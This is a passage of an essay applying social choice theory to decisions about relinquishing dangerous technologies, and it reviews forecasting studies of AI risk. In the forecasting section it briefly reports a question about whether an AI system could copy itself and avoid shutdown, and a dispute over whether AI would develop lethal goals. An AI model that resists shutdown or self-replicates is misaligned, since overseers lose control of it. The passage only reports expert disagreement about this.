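Weights matter because rankings leave out how strongly people feel. Arrow excluded this information on purpose because he thought it made no sense to add one person's satisfaction to another's. But suppose it did make sense, and each group could score the policies from 0 to 10 on a common scale.

| Group | B | L | O |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban group | 10 | 6 | 0 |
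| Licence group | 0 | 10 | 4 |
| Open group | 5 | 0 | 10 |
| Total | 15 | 16 | 14 |

These scores match the original rankings, but the totals don't form a cycle, and licensing wins narrowly. Harsanyi (1955), in *Cardinal welfare, individualistic ethics, and interpersonal comparisons of utility*, derived a rule of this kind from assumptions about rational and ethical preference. It takes the value of a policy *x* to society to be a weighted sum:

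*W*(*x*) = *w*₁*u*₁(*x*) + *w*₂*u*₂(*x*) + … + *w*ₙ*u*ₙ(*x*)

Here *u*₁(*x*) is the value of policy *x* to the first person, *w*₁ is that person's weight, and so on for all *n* people.

In his Nobel lecture, *The Possibility of Social Choice*, Sen (1999) explains that Arrow's impossibility remains even if we know how strongly each person feels on that person's own private scale. But once we can compare people with one another, even roughly, some rules satisfy all of Arrow's requirements.

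Somebody still has to set the weights. If the ban group's scores count double, the totals are 25 for B, 22 for L and 14 for O, and the ban wins. If the open group's count double, they are 20, 16 and 24, and open development wins. Each group could make a case for special treatment. The ban group might say that ten points cannot express a fear of extinction, and the licence group might say the same about children who will die without the cures. (The scores also mix what people want with how likely they think a disaster is, which is a separate source of disagreement.)

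Harsanyi thought that the more is known about individuals, the more the weights can rest on facts rather than value judgments. We know far too little about billions of people, and ballots don't provide that information. Asking people how satisfied they are introduces a bias because, as Sen points out, the very poor often learn to want only what they can get, so their answers would understate what they stand to gain or lose. Sen prefers to compare the opportunities people actually have, but then someone must judge which opportunities matter most.

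Grades are an easier way to add information. Suppose people grade each policy excellent, good, acceptable, poor or terrible, and the policy with the best middle grade wins. The ban group might grade B excellent, L good and O terrible. The licence group might grade L excellent, O acceptable and B terrible, and the open group might grade O excellent, B poor and L terrible. L's middle grade is then good, O's is acceptable and B's is poor, so licensing wins. Grading satisfies versions of all five of Arrow's conditions, and Arrow acknowledged in a 2012 interview that his theorem did not cover it. But grading works only if people mean much the same thing by "poor". If one group's "poor" could be another's "good", the grades carry no more information than rankings do, and a closely related theorem applies.

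### Leaving some choices open

A collective ranking does not have to compare everything. Sen gives the example of Emperor Nero, who supposedly enjoyed watching Rome burn. We can be confident that his gain was smaller than the combined loss of all the other Romans, even though nobody can measure either exactly.

The same approach settles part of the example once we add another outcome, an unregulated arms race (R). The ban and licence groups give R 0 points. The open group gives it 1, which is one more than it gives licensing, so people do not unanimously prefer licensing to an arms race. But licensing has 16 points in total and the arms race has 1, so the open group's points would have to count more than sixteen times as much as everyone else's for the arms race to score higher. If people can agree only that no group's points should count more than twice as much as another's, then B, L and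 O all rank above R, but their order among themselves stays undecided, because each can beat either of the others under some permitted set of weights.

I think this is the most promising of the escapes for Joy's purposes, since rough agreement about weights is much easier to imagine than exact agreement. A stricter version does without weights altogether and ranks one option above another only when everybody prefers it. That gives every person on Earth a veto, and with billions of voters hardly any comparison would survive. (Sen also proved that even respect for unanimous preferences can clash with individual rights.)

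When an incomplete ranking leaves a choice open, the default stays in place. If a technology is legal until governments agree otherwise, then failing to choose among B, L and O has the same result as choosing O, even though two thirds of the people in the example prefer licensing.

### How often majorities go in circles

How much this matters depends partly on how common cycles are. Suppose three people each pick one of the six possible strict rankings of three options at random. Of the 216 combinations, 12 (5.6 per cent) produce a cycle. With very many people, the figure rises only to about 9 per cent. Adding options makes more difference, and with five options and very many people, the chance that no option beats all the others is about 25 per cent.

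But people do not choose their opinions at random. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* reports that even small systematic departures from randomness can make cycles much rarer, and election surveys also suggest that cycles are rare. Barbaro and Kurella used surveys from 253 national elections in 59 countries, in which about 424,000 people had rated parties or candidates on an eleven-point scale. They turned the ratings into rankings and compared every pair. None of the 212 parliamentary elections had a cycle at the top. One of the 41 presidential elections did, Peru's in 2011, but it disappeared when Barbaro and Kurella reweighted the sample to correct for under-represented voters. Across all the elections, they found cycles in five of 8,099 sets of three parties or candidates.

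An earlier paper, *On the (Sample) Condorcet Efficiency of Majority Rule*, also found few cycles in samples from German, French and American election surveys.

Barbaro and Kurella trace their result to ideology. People give lower ratings to parties that are further from them on the left–right scale, so they seldom rank a centrist party last. Cycles can be avoided even when some people's preferences are not single-peaked. In the 2017 Dutch election, about 80 per cent of respondents had single-peaked preferences over the three leading parties in the pairwise contests, and there was no cycle even though two of the majorities were very narrow.

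This is strong evidence about elections, but it applies only partly to a worldwide decision about technology, because nobody in these surveys was ranking options such as treaties on pathogens. Parties have had decades to arrange themselves from left to right, and voters have had as long to learn the arrangement.

In his lecture, Sen expects majority decisions to be thoroughly inconsistent when people are dividing something up and each cares only about their own share. Suppose three blocs of equal size must share twelve laboratory licences. An equal split of 4, 4 and 4 loses to 6, 6 and 0, because two blocs gain. That loses to 7, 0 and 5, which loses to 0, 6 and 6, and so on endlessly. But Sen expects voters to be fairly united when a government has failed to prevent a famine. Preventing a man-made plague looks more like preventing a famine, but any treaty to do so would also have to share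 out costs and licences. Majorities might therefore be consistent about the treaty's purpose but keep replacing one set of terms with another.

### What follows for Joy

The condition that matters most here is unrestricted domain, which requires a rule to work for every pattern of preferences people could have. Arrow's theorem shows that any such rule will break one of the other conditions for at least some patterns. It does not show that people's actual preferences form one of those patterns. If all three groups ranked a ban first, any sensible rule would choose the ban. Whether people can agree about a given technology depends on what they think of it, so the theorem does not support the claim that they cannot.

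Arrow's theorem also doesn't support the emphasis that Postrel and More put on the world's six billion people. The theorem applies with as few as two people and three options, and a cycle can arise with only three people. The twelve households could deadlock over their courtyard in the same way, while billions of people whose preferences lined up would have no difficulty. A larger population may well hold more varied views and is certainly harder to bring to a negotiating table, but those problems are separate from the one Arrow found.

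Joy's conditional is also consistent with the theorem, because a voting rule would have little to reconcile if people already shared their goals and reasons. The theorem matters when they don't and someone hopes to work out what humanity wants from people's existing rankings. No neutral method will always do this. Someone has to choose the options, the order of voting or the weights, and in the example each of those choices could change the winner.

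This makes agreeing on a procedure harder than it sounds, though governing the technology still doesn't require agreement on goals. Once the ban group knows that one voting order leads to a ban and another to open development, it has as much reason to fight over the order as over the policy.

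## Disagreement about risks as well as goals

Arrow's theorem takes voters' rankings as given, as the previous examples did, but with a dangerous technology the reasons behind the rankings matter a great deal. One person may want a ban because she dislikes the world the technology would bring, and another because he expects the technology to leak. Evidence could show that he is wrong about the leak, but not that she is wrong to dislike that world.

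Even people who want exactly the same things may disagree about what a technology will do, and then they still can't settle whether to relinquish it. Postrel did not mention this problem for Joy. Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler (2004), in *Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes*, remark that everyone wants peace and prosperity but that people differ widely on how to get them. *Why They Disagree*, an analysis of arguments about AI risk on Lex Fridman's podcast, similarly observes that these disputes persist although both sides want AI to benefit humanity and want to avoid catastrophe. Joy also asked for agreement on "where we were headed", which perhaps includes forecasts. If so, his condition is even harder to meet than it looked.

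### A unanimous vote for opposite reasons

Suppose two groups of equal size must decide whether to develop a technology that will either spread widely or stay in a few hands. Group A would be glad to have it in a few well-guarded laboratories but dreads anyone being able to use it. Group B would welcome wide access but dreads a monopoly. Not developing it is worth 0 to both groups. The values of the other outcomes, in units that count equally for everyone, are as follows.

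| | If it spreads | If it stays in few hands | Group's estimate of the chance that it spreads | What the group expects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | −9 | +11 | 90% | −7 |
| Group B | +11 | −9 | 10% | −7 |
| Average | +1 | +1 | | |

Group A expects 0.9 × (−9) + 0.1 × 11 = −7. Group B expects 0.1 × 11 + 0.9 × (−9), which is also −7, so both vote to stop. Yet whether or not the technology spreads, the average result across the two groups is 1, which is better than stopping.

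Mongin (2016) named this pattern in *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle*. Unanimity is spurious when people share a preference but not the reasons for it. He imagines a poor country whose people all want a bridge to a richer neighbour. Some expect the bridge to end the old way of life, which they despise. The rest love the old way of life and expect the bridge to add only a little convenience. Mongin argues that an international organisation deciding whether to pay for the bridge should give no weight to this unanimity.

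Gilboa and his co-authors give the example of a duel in which the winner gets +1, the loser gets −5, and backing down is worth 0 to each man. Neither will fight unless he is more than five-sixths sure of winning, so if both fight, at least one of them has badly overestimated his chances.

Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler (2013) later proposed a test for such cases in *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance*. They point out that beliefs, unlike tastes, can be wrong, so they would count a unanimous preference only if a single set of beliefs could justify it for everyone. The vote to stop fails this test because Group A wants to stop only if the chance of spreading is above 55 per cent, and Group B only if it is below 45 per cent. If both put the chance at 50 per cent, each would expect +1 and both would vote to go ahead.

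It does not follow that a government should go ahead. Mongin says that spurious unanimity gives an observer no reason to adopt the opposite preference. The average of +1 combines a gain of 11 for one group with a loss of 9 for the other, and is meaningful only if the two can be compared. If the winners could make a binding promise to give the losers 10 units, each group would be certain of +1, and both should prefer development on those terms. Without such a promise, a government that went ahead would inflict a serious loss on people who had voted against the risk.

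Mongin also separates the claim that a unanimous preference shows which option is better from the democratic principle that a people may decide for itself. He thinks spurious agreement creates a problem for the democratic principle, but not a fatal one. That seems the right way to treat a vote to relinquish. The vote can bind the two groups as a decision, though it is no evidence that stopping is good for them. It is also a fragile decision, since Group A will change sides as soon as it comes to trust the guards. (People who back the same rule for different but compatible reasons are in a much better position.)

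### Combining beliefs and values

A government could instead combine everybody's forecasts into one probability and everybody's values into one scale, and then pick the option with the highest expected value. In the example, the average forecast is 50 per cent and the average result is +1, so the government would develop a technology that every citizen had voted to stop.

Changing the weights on the forecasts would not help, because the average result is +1 whether or not the technology spreads. The government would go ahead even if it took all its forecasts from Group A. To respect the vote, it has to favour the same group on both forecasts and values. For instance, it could use Group A's forecasts and values, which give −7.

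Hylland and Zeckhauser (1979), in *The Impossibility of Bayesian Group Decision Making with Separate Aggregation of Beliefs*, proved that the difficulty is general. They required the group's beliefs to depend only on its members' beliefs, and its values only on its members' values. They also required the group to adopt any belief that all its members share, and never to choose an option when every member prefers another. Only a procedure that always adopts the beliefs of one member, a dictator, can meet all these requirements.

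Mongin (1995), in *Consistent Bayesian Aggregation*, dropped the assumption that the government handles beliefs and values separately. He required only that society's preferences respect unanimity and be as coherent as a rational individual's, meaning that a single set of probabilities and values could account for all of them. If society has to follow its members only when they all strictly prefer one option, it must copy one person's probabilities or one person's values. If it must also adopt the preference of some members when everybody else is indifferent, no rule works. Both results need technical conditions, roughly that people's beliefs and values differ enough. Harsanyi's weighted sum avoided the problem because he assumed that everybody agreed on the probabilities.

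Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler respond by weakening the unanimity requirement. They would have society respect a unanimous preference between options only when everyone agrees on how likely each option's outcomes are. They prove that society meets this condition exactly when its values are a weighted sum of people's values and its probabilities are a weighted average of people's probabilities. (Further conditions are needed to guarantee that everyone's weight is positive.) Under their proposal, society need not follow the vote to stop, because the groups disagree about the chance of spreading.

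Shared beliefs can also mislead. Suppose a containment system fails only if two parts are both faulty, and each part independently has a 10 per cent chance of a fault. Two engineers inspect one part each, and both find a fault. Each then puts the chance of failure at 10 per cent, which is the chance that the other part is faulty. They agree, so averaging their estimates also gives 10 per cent. But an engineer who had found no fault would have said zero, so anyone who hears both estimates can work out that the system is certain to fail.

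Mongin makes the same point with balls drawn from an urn, and Pivato and Tchouante (2024), in *Bayesian social aggregation with almost-objective uncertainty*, call such cases "complementary ignorance". Dietrich (2021), in *Fully Bayesian Aggregation*, defends a geometric average of beliefs, which multiplies people's probabilities for each possible state of the world instead of adding them. That would give the right answer here, since the only state neither engineer has ruled out is that both parts are faulty. Pivato and Tchouante still doubt that one formula suits every situation. They regard forming a collective belief as a problem of knowledge and weighing people's interests as a problem of ethics, and they see no reason why one theorem should solve both.

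This advice is sensible for governing technology. A panel estimating the chance of a leak should consider what each member knows, but people's interests deserve weight whether or not they know anything about laboratories. However, following the advice means a government will sometimes have to overrule a preference that everyone shares.

### Voting on the reasons or on the result

Suppose the panel has three judges, who follow the rule "relinquish if and only if the danger is grave and no safeguard works".

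| | Is the danger grave? | Does every safeguard fail? | Relinquish? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Judge 2 | Yes | No | No |
| Judge 3 | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each judge has reasoned correctly, but as a group they hold that the danger is grave, that every safeguard fails, and that nobody should relinquish the technology. The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit call this the discursive dilemma. Joy's case for relinquishment has much the same structure, since he argued that the danger was grave and that neither shields nor escape would work. Even if each step persuaded a majority of the public, a majority could still reject his conclusion.

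List and Pettit (2001) proved in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments* that no procedure can guarantee a complete and consistent set of collective judgments if it accepts every consistent combination of individual judgments, treats all the judges alike and settles every question by the same method.

As with Arrow's theorem, the problem can disappear if opinions fit a single ordering. *A Possibility Theorem on Aggregation Over Multiple Interconnected Propositions* (List, 2002) showed that majorities are consistent when the judges can be placed in a line so that, on each question, everyone who answers yes is on one side and everyone who answers no is on the other. If Judge 3 came to believe that a safeguard would work, the three could be placed in such a line, from most to least alarmed. The majority would then hold that the danger was grave but manageable, and would decline to relinquish.

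Otherwise the panel must choose what to vote on. If it votes on the two conditions and draws the conclusion from them, it relinquishes the technology. If it votes directly on relinquishment, it decides against it, and it cannot give the public a majority's reasons for the decision. Voting on the conditions gives a panel more coherent reasons, which helps when it has to explain a ban to the people who lose by it. But it can also produce a decision that nobody supports. Suppose there is a third condition, that other countries would comply, and each judge rejects a different one of the three. Every condition then passes by two votes to one, although all three judges oppose relinquishment. Their unanimous opposition is spurious in Mongin's sense, however, because each judge opposes relinquishment for a reason that the other two reject.

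### Whether factual disagreement fades

These difficulties would shrink if people who disagreed about facts could talk until they agreed. The mathematician Robert Aumann proved in 1976 that two people's probability estimates must be equal under certain assumptions. Both people start with the same prior probabilities, meaning the ones they held before getting any private information, and revise them correctly as they learn. Their current estimates are also common knowledge, which means that each knows the other's estimate, each knows that the other knows, and so on without end.

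The two engineers, for example, do not need to exchange their inspection reports. As soon as each hears the other say "10 per cent", each infers that the other has found a fault, and both raise their estimates to 100 per cent.

Real people can violate all of the assumptions. They make mistakes when they revise their estimates, and they may doubt that the other side is honest or competent. The assumption of shared priors looks especially doubtful for a technology with no track record. Nobody has a long series of past cases for estimating the chance that self-replicating machines will escape, so people rely on general views about how fast the world changes and how well societies cope.

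### Sceptical and worried forecasters

In April and May 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute tried to narrow one such disagreement. It recruited 11 people who were sceptical that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 and 11 who were worried that it would. Nine of the sceptics were "superforecasters", people with an excellent record of forecasting world events. The worried participants were all specialists, referred by staff of the project's funder, Open Philanthropy, and by the effective altruism community.

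Over eight weeks, the participants read, debated online and on video calls, and made forecasts. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on this and the median worried participant spent 31. The participants also looked for questions whose answers would change their minds, mostly ones that would be answered by 2030.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* reports that the two sides' estimates hardly converged. The sceptics' median estimate of the chance of catastrophe went from 0.10 to 0.12 per cent and the worried group's from 25 to 20 per cent, and many participants did not attribute their changes to the arguments. Misunderstanding probably did not cause the disagreement, because each side could summarise the other's case well. One of the best questions they found for narrowing the gap was whether evaluators would discover that an AI system could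 copy itself and avoid shutdown, but the institute expected the answer to close only about 5 per cent of it.

Both the worried participants and the sceptics gave roughly a 90 per cent chance that AI would outperform people in nearly all economically relevant mental work by 2100. They disagreed about how soon AI would go far beyond that, whether it would develop lethal goals, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society would respond. The median worried participant expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2045, and the median sceptic expected this in 2450. But the worried participants put the chance of a broader set of terrible outcomes over the next thousand years at 40 per cent, and the sceptics put it at 30 per cent. Much of their apparent disagreement about whether AI was dangerous was therefore about timing.

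The study had 22 participants, chosen because they disagreed, so it is weak evidence about how often discussion works in general. It shows that intelligence, effort and mutual understanding are not always enough to produce agreement, and differing priors would explain why. If both sides saw evidence that was ten times as likely in a world heading for catastrophe as in one that was not, a 20 per cent estimate of the risk of catastrophe would rise to about 71 per cent, but a 0.12 per cent estimate would rise only to about 1.2 per cent.

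Those forecasts are now historical, and AI has since advanced much faster than most forecasters expected. *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports the first results of a larger tournament that the institute ran in 2022. Superforecasters had given an average probability of 9.7 per cent to the progress that AI later made on four benchmarks, and specialists had given it 24.6 per cent. AI reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, an outcome to which superforecasters had given a 2.3 per cent chance.

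Late in 2025, the institute's panel of AI experts gave a median chance of 60 per cent that AI would solve or substantially help to solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a famous set of mathematical problems, by 2040 (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*). AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, according to Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. Todd finds that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated recent progress the most. Forecasters came close, however, on a test of very hard mathematics. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports a median forecast of 40 per cent and a best result of 40.7 per cent.

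This record supports the worried group on timing and counts against the sceptics' assumption that the world usually changes slowly. It is much weaker evidence about whether advanced AI would have lethal goals or whether society would contain it. In the 2022 tournament, the institute found no significant correlation between accuracy on short-term questions and beliefs about long-term risk, so we cannot use a good record on benchmarks to decide whose estimate of catastrophe to trust. Most of the 2023 project's questions will have answers in 2030.

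Better forecasting tools may help before then. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander (2026) reports that AI forecasters now equal or beat the best humans on ordinary questions. But he lists conditional forecasts, which predict what will happen *if* something else does, among the remaining challenges. A decision about relinquishment needs a conditional forecast, and that forecast may never be tested. If Groups A and B vote to stop, for example, neither will find out whether the technology would have spread.

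## The case for having no common goal

People who disagree about both values and facts will seldom share a goal, but several writers argue that a free society does not need one. Postrel drew on this tradition in her reply to Joy. Its best-known statement comes from Friedrich Hayek, an Austrian-born economist in London who warned wartime Britain against running its economy by a single plan.

### Hayek on planning

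In the chapter "Planning and Democracy" of *The Road to Serfdom*, Hayek (1944) argues against "planning", by which he means an authority directing a society's resources towards particular ends. He has no objection to foresight itself.

His argument begins with the choices a planner must make, such as whether to spend money on higher pay for nurses or more services for patients, and on milk for children or on farm workers. Phrases like "the common good" are too vague to settle such choices. To settle them all consistently, the planner would need a complete ethical code that ranked every need of every person.

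Hayek says no such code exists. People in a free society choose between competing values all the time, but they have never had to form a common view about most of these choices. No one could write the code either, because nobody can know more than a tiny fraction of what other people need. This argument does not assume that people are selfish, since even someone who cared about everyone would know the needs of only a few.

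Agreement also shrinks as governments do more. Almost everybody supports some functions of the state and a large majority supports others, but eventually there are nearly as many opinions as citizens. People can overlook this if they agree to have a plan before they discuss what it is for. Hayek compares them to people who commit to travelling together without agreeing on a destination, and who may end up on a journey that most of them do not want. Every member of a parliament might prefer a plan of some kind to none, even though no particular plan could win a majority against having none. Voting on the plan clause by clause would not help, because its parts have to fit together, like those of a military campaign.

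Parliament therefore hands the job to experts. The experts must decide whose needs matter more, as well as technical details, so they impose their own ranking on everyone else. If several boards each plan one industry, somebody has to combine their plans, and an impatient public begins to call for a leader who can get things done. Hayek thought Germany had reached this stage before Hitler took power.

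This last step is the weakest. Hayek noted that German authorities directly controlled the use of 53 per cent of national income in 1928, and he believed that a state controlling that much indirectly controls almost everything else. Yet French governments have spent more than half of the country's output for decades, and they still lose elections. Much of that money pays for pensions and health care under published rules, which is far from directing the whole economy.

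The earlier steps in Hayek's argument don't depend on his prediction of dictatorship, and they count heavily against Joy's hope for agreement on goals. Hayek expected even less agreement between countries than within them. He doubted that a Norwegian fisherman would give up his own prospects to help a Portuguese one, and he thought that planning for peoples with very different ideals would have to rely on force.

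### Many communities and many experiments

In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, the American philosopher Robert Nozick (1974) proposes a framework in which people with different ideals can each pursue their own by forming communities on whatever terms they like. Members may accept strict rules, but they can leave, and Nozick insists that "no one can impose his own utopian vision upon others".

Nozick doubts that one kind of life could be best for everybody. Even if one were, he thinks people and their relationships are so complex that it is "enormously unlikely" that anyone could design the ideal society (quoted in Essential Scholars' *The Essential Robert Nozick*, 2023). He would rather let people try many communities and leave the ones that disappoint them. The only government above these communities would be a minimal state, which protects life, liberty, property and contracts. The philosopher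 Ralf Bader says this part of Nozick's book is meant to support the minimal state without relying on moral premises, so it might persuade readers who reject Nozick's theory of rights.

Under this framework, the twelve households would not need to agree about their courtyard. Those who wanted a garden could move to a building that had one.

Postrel, in *The Future and Its Enemies*, makes a similar case about technology. She contrasts "dynamism", or open-ended trial and error, with "stasis", which appeals to reactionaries who value stability and technocrats who value control. Technocrats, she writes, look for the "one best way" and want a single blueprint for everyone. In 1974, for example, American officials drew up a plan to ration petrol at up to 41, 37 or 33 gallons a month, depending on the quality of a driver's local public transport. Postrel doubts that officials could know who needed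 the extra four gallons.

She does want rules, but general ones that let people work out more specific rules for themselves. Her essay *The Bonds of Life*, published in Reason, takes an example from the political scientist Elinor Ostrom. In the 1970s the fishers of Alanya, in Turkey, were exhausting their stocks and sometimes fighting over the best places. After more than a decade of experiments, they settled on a rota that gives every boat two turns a year at each spot. Anyone who takes a good spot out of turn will meet the fisher whose turn it is. National law permitted the arrangement, but no official could have designed it without spending a long time fishing there.

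This is good evidence for local knowledge but weaker evidence that people can do without common aims, because the fishers all wanted the fish to last and belonged to a cooperative through which they could make rules.

Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025) apply the argument to AI in *Societal and technological progress as sewing an ever-growing … quilt*. Most of them work at Google DeepMind, though they wrote in a personal capacity. They reject the assumption that rational people would converge on one ethics if they had enough time and information. Borrowing an image from the philosopher Richard Rorty, they compare society to a quilt in which communities are the patches, and courts, traffic laws and habits of compromise are the stitches. People may obey a ruling they dislike because they accept the court's authority, fear the police, benefit from the system or are used to it. They propose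 letting communities shape the AI systems they use, and dividing authority over those systems among users, developers and regulators.

They point out that people have managed to live together despite deep disagreements. But for nearly all of that history, no community could have destroyed all the others. They partly allow for this by insisting that no community should grow dominant enough to threaten society as a whole, a condition every community would have to respect.

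### Whether a ban is a plan

Hayek's argument leaves more room for governing technology than his reputation suggests. He accepts common action wherever people agree, and he thinks they agree most easily on means that each can use for their own purposes. A road, for example, is useful to people who are going to different places. Freedom from engineered plagues is similarly useful to almost everyone, because people have to be alive to pursue their goals, however different those goals are.

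Leibo and colleagues object that "prevent human extinction" sounds uncontroversial only as a slogan. A specific policy raises the questions of what it may sacrifice and which parts of human life it must preserve, and people in some cultures put sacred values above survival. More, too, ranked other goals above survival. But Hayek's point requires only that nearly everyone finds survival useful, whatever they value most. The disagreement about what to sacrifice for survival is harder to avoid.

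Hayek also distinguishes general rules from plans, comparing the difference to that between setting a Highway Code and ordering people where to drive. He accepts bans on poisonous substances, limits on working hours and building regulations. He also accepts direct regulation of factory smoke, because nobody can confine the damage to the factory's owner or to people who have agreed to put up with it. Such rules should apply to everyone alike, be announced in advance and be meant to last. They should not be a means of helping or harming particular people.

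A ban on building machines that can copy themselves in the natural environment passes these tests. People can still pursue any goal they like by other means, and the legislator does not have to rank all human needs.

Other kinds of control fit Hayek's ideal less well. A board that licenses pathogen research by judging each laboratory on its merits has the kind of discretion he distrusted. A published safety standard that any laboratory could try to meet would be closer to his ideal. Relinquishing a whole field of knowledge would be further from it, because somebody would have to keep deciding which new experiments belonged to the field, and would gradually come to direct research. A ban on a product that only three companies can make is general in form, but everybody knows whom it will hurt. Hayek concedes that his distinction blurs when such immediate effects become important.

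He says the only question about banning a poison is whether the gains exceed the social costs. Most disagreement about pathogen research is over the same question. People who fear a leak will weigh the gains and costs differently from people who hope for cures, but they have only this one comparison to make, which is far less than working out a complete ethical code.

Postrel called Joy's proposal a master plan, but a narrow ban need not be one by Hayek's tests. Hayek even wanted an international authority with the power to stop countries from harming their neighbours. He thought nations might agree on "the rules of the game", but never on how to rank their needs. But he blamed the weakness of the League of Nations on the attempt to include the whole world, and he preferred a smaller, stronger union. A smaller union makes sense for customs, but it would protect its members poorly against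 a plague, which could start in a country that had not joined.

### When nobody can leave

Trial and error works well when failures stay small. People can leave an unhappy commune, and Alanya's fishers can lose a season to a bad rota. But if one community engineers a pathogen and it escapes, it will kill people in communities that wanted nothing to do with it, and those people can't avoid it by moving elsewhere.

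Suppose that 100 communities are each free to try an experiment that would kill everyone. Each investigates carefully and has only a 1 per cent chance of wrongly concluding that the experiment is safe. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that at least one community goes ahead is about 63 per cent. The experiment would also kill the communities that had judged it correctly, leaving nobody to learn from the error.

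One of Postrel's own principles supports restraint. She writes in Reason that nobody should have the privilege of "conducting experiments insulated from the effects of failure". She is referring to people who want to shut out critics and competitors, but the principle also applies to a laboratory whose mistake would harm billions of strangers. The laboratory would bear only a tiny share of the harm, and no insurer could pay for the rest. Postrel told Joy that people need more knowledge so that they can recover from disasters, but that answer works only for disasters that leave enough survivors.

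In Nozick's theoretical model, a community can affect its neighbours only by attracting their members, but he recognised that real communities also have to defend themselves and settle disputes. His minimal state could stop one of them from spreading a plague, just as it could stop a murderer. Risk is harder to handle, because a rule against imposing any risk would ban driving, while a rule against only actual harm would apply too late. Nozick would let the state ban some risky acts if the people disadvantaged by the ban receive compensation, but this does not determine whose consent a global risk would need. There is also no minimal state for the whole world, so his framework has the same gap that Hayek wanted an international authority to fill.

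Leibo and colleagues acknowledge that even people who all want to prevent extinction face a collective action problem, since each may wait for someone else to start or rely on others to contribute. They propose building institutions that reward contributors and punish free riders. Such institutions can work without shared values, provided they have enough power to make the punishment effective.

### Sen's liberal paradox

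Hayek, Nozick and Postrel all rely on a protected sphere in which people decide for themselves. In 1970 Amartya Sen showed that differences over goals can still cause trouble when everyone has such a sphere, even if the only question is who reads a novel.

Sen, in *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal*, imagines two people and one copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*. Either one of them reads it or nobody does. Lewd would enjoy the book but would enjoy even more the thought of Prude having to read it. Prude wants nobody to read it, but would sooner suffer through it himself than let Lewd have the pleasure. Futility Closet's *The Liberal Paradox* (2020) sets out their rankings:

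| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lewd | Prude reads | Lewd reads | Nobody reads |
| Prude | Nobody reads | Prude reads | Lewd reads |

Suppose that each person has the final say about his own reading, and that society respects any preference they share.

- Prude reads or nobody reads: this is Prude's business, so it is better that nobody reads.
- Lewd reads or nobody reads: this is Lewd's business, so it is better that Lewd reads.
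- Lewd reads or Prude reads: both men prefer that Prude reads.

The result is a cycle, so any outcome society chooses either overrides one man's decision about his own reading or rejects an alternative that both men prefer. Sen proved that any rule that gives at least two people the final say over one pair of options each, and also respects unanimity, will face this conflict for some set of preferences.

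An obvious solution, a deal in which Prude reads the book and Lewd does not, would be hard to enforce without being illiberal. Prude would be tempted to leave the book unopened, so somebody would have to watch him read.

Another reply is that meddlesome preferences, such as Prude's horror at what Lewd reads and Lewd's delight in Prude's discomfort, perhaps should not count. If each man's wishes count only for his own reading, Lewd reads the book and the cycle disappears. Sen came to favour limiting the weight of unanimous preferences in such cases. Ignoring meddlesome preferences would also help with some disputes about technology, such as objections to a stranger's use of a harmless drug. It would not help with engineered pathogens, because people who object to a neighbour's plague laboratory are trying to protect their own lives.

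Nozick replies that rights should not be part of a social ranking. People fix some features of the world by exercising their rights, and society may choose only among the possibilities that remain. Prude uses his right by not reading and Lewd uses his by reading, so there is nothing left to vote on. This removes the contradiction but leaves a collective action problem, because both men would still prefer a different outcome.

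Sen suggests in his original paper that liberty may ultimately depend less on rules for collective choice than on people coming to respect one another's personal choices. If so, a society without a common goal still needs tolerance as a widely shared value.

Nozick's reply also assumes that people know where each person's rights end. This is fairly clear with a novel. With a pathogen, the scientist may claim a right to do research and the neighbours a right not to be put in danger. Either right would settle the question without a vote, but the first would allow the research and the second would forbid it. Nozick allows that one might think the problem belongs in politics when moral philosophy is unclear and people's judgements conflict. The neighbours and the scientist would then have to agree on a limit, or at least on a procedure for setting one.

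## What surveys and group discussions show about agreement

Whether people could agree on such a limit is partly a question of fact. Postrel treated disagreement as obvious and Joy hoped people would overcome it, but neither had much evidence about how much people disagreed. Psychologists, pollsters and the United Nations have since collected a good deal of it, and have found that people agree much more readily on broad aims than on what to give up for them.

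### What people value

In *Value Hierarchies across Cultures*, Schwartz and Bardi (2001) looked for similarities in values across cultures, whereas most research on the subject has looked for differences. Their respondents rated 56 or 57 values, such as honesty, wealth and social justice, as guiding principles in their own lives, on a scale from −1 ("opposed to my principles") to 7 ("of supreme importance"). Schwartz and Bardi grouped the values into ten types and ranked the types by their average ratings. Their main data came from representative or nearly representative samples in 13 countries, and they checked the results against data from about 14,000 schoolteachers in 56 countries and 19,000 students in 54.

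Benevolence (being helpful, honest and loyal to people close to oneself) ranked first, followed by self-direction and universalism (concern for everybody's welfare, including strangers'). Power ranked last. On average, a country's ratings correlated at 0.92 with those of the other countries in the main samples, where 1 would be a perfect match. Even Chile, which had the lowest correlation of the 13, reached 0.80. Teachers and students in black African countries were the main exception. They rated conformity highest and gave unusually little weight to self-direction, and the African student samples correlated with the worldwide pattern at only 0.73.

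This is more agreement than Postrel's remark suggests, but the respondents did not have to give anything up. They rated abstract words one at a time, a task that Schwartz and Bardi themselves consider unsuitable for some populations. Similar rankings can also hide differences. Teachers and students ranked the ten types almost identically, yet their ratings differed significantly on eight of them. If someone ranks benevolence just above universalism, we still do not know how much risk to strangers he would accept for a drug that might save his daughter.

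Jackson and Medvedev (2024), in *Worldwide divergence of values*, examined whether countries are growing more alike, using World Values Survey answers from 406,185 people in 76 countries between 1981 and 2022. For each of 40 questions, they scaled the answers from 0 to 1, averaged them within each country, and measured how widely the national averages were spread. The spread grew for 27 questions, including by 141 per cent on whether homosexuality is justifiable and by 42 per cent on whether children should learn obedience. In each country's first survey, 39 per cent of Australians and 32 per cent of Pakistanis named obedience as an important quality in a child. In the latest surveys, the figures were 18 and 49 per cent.

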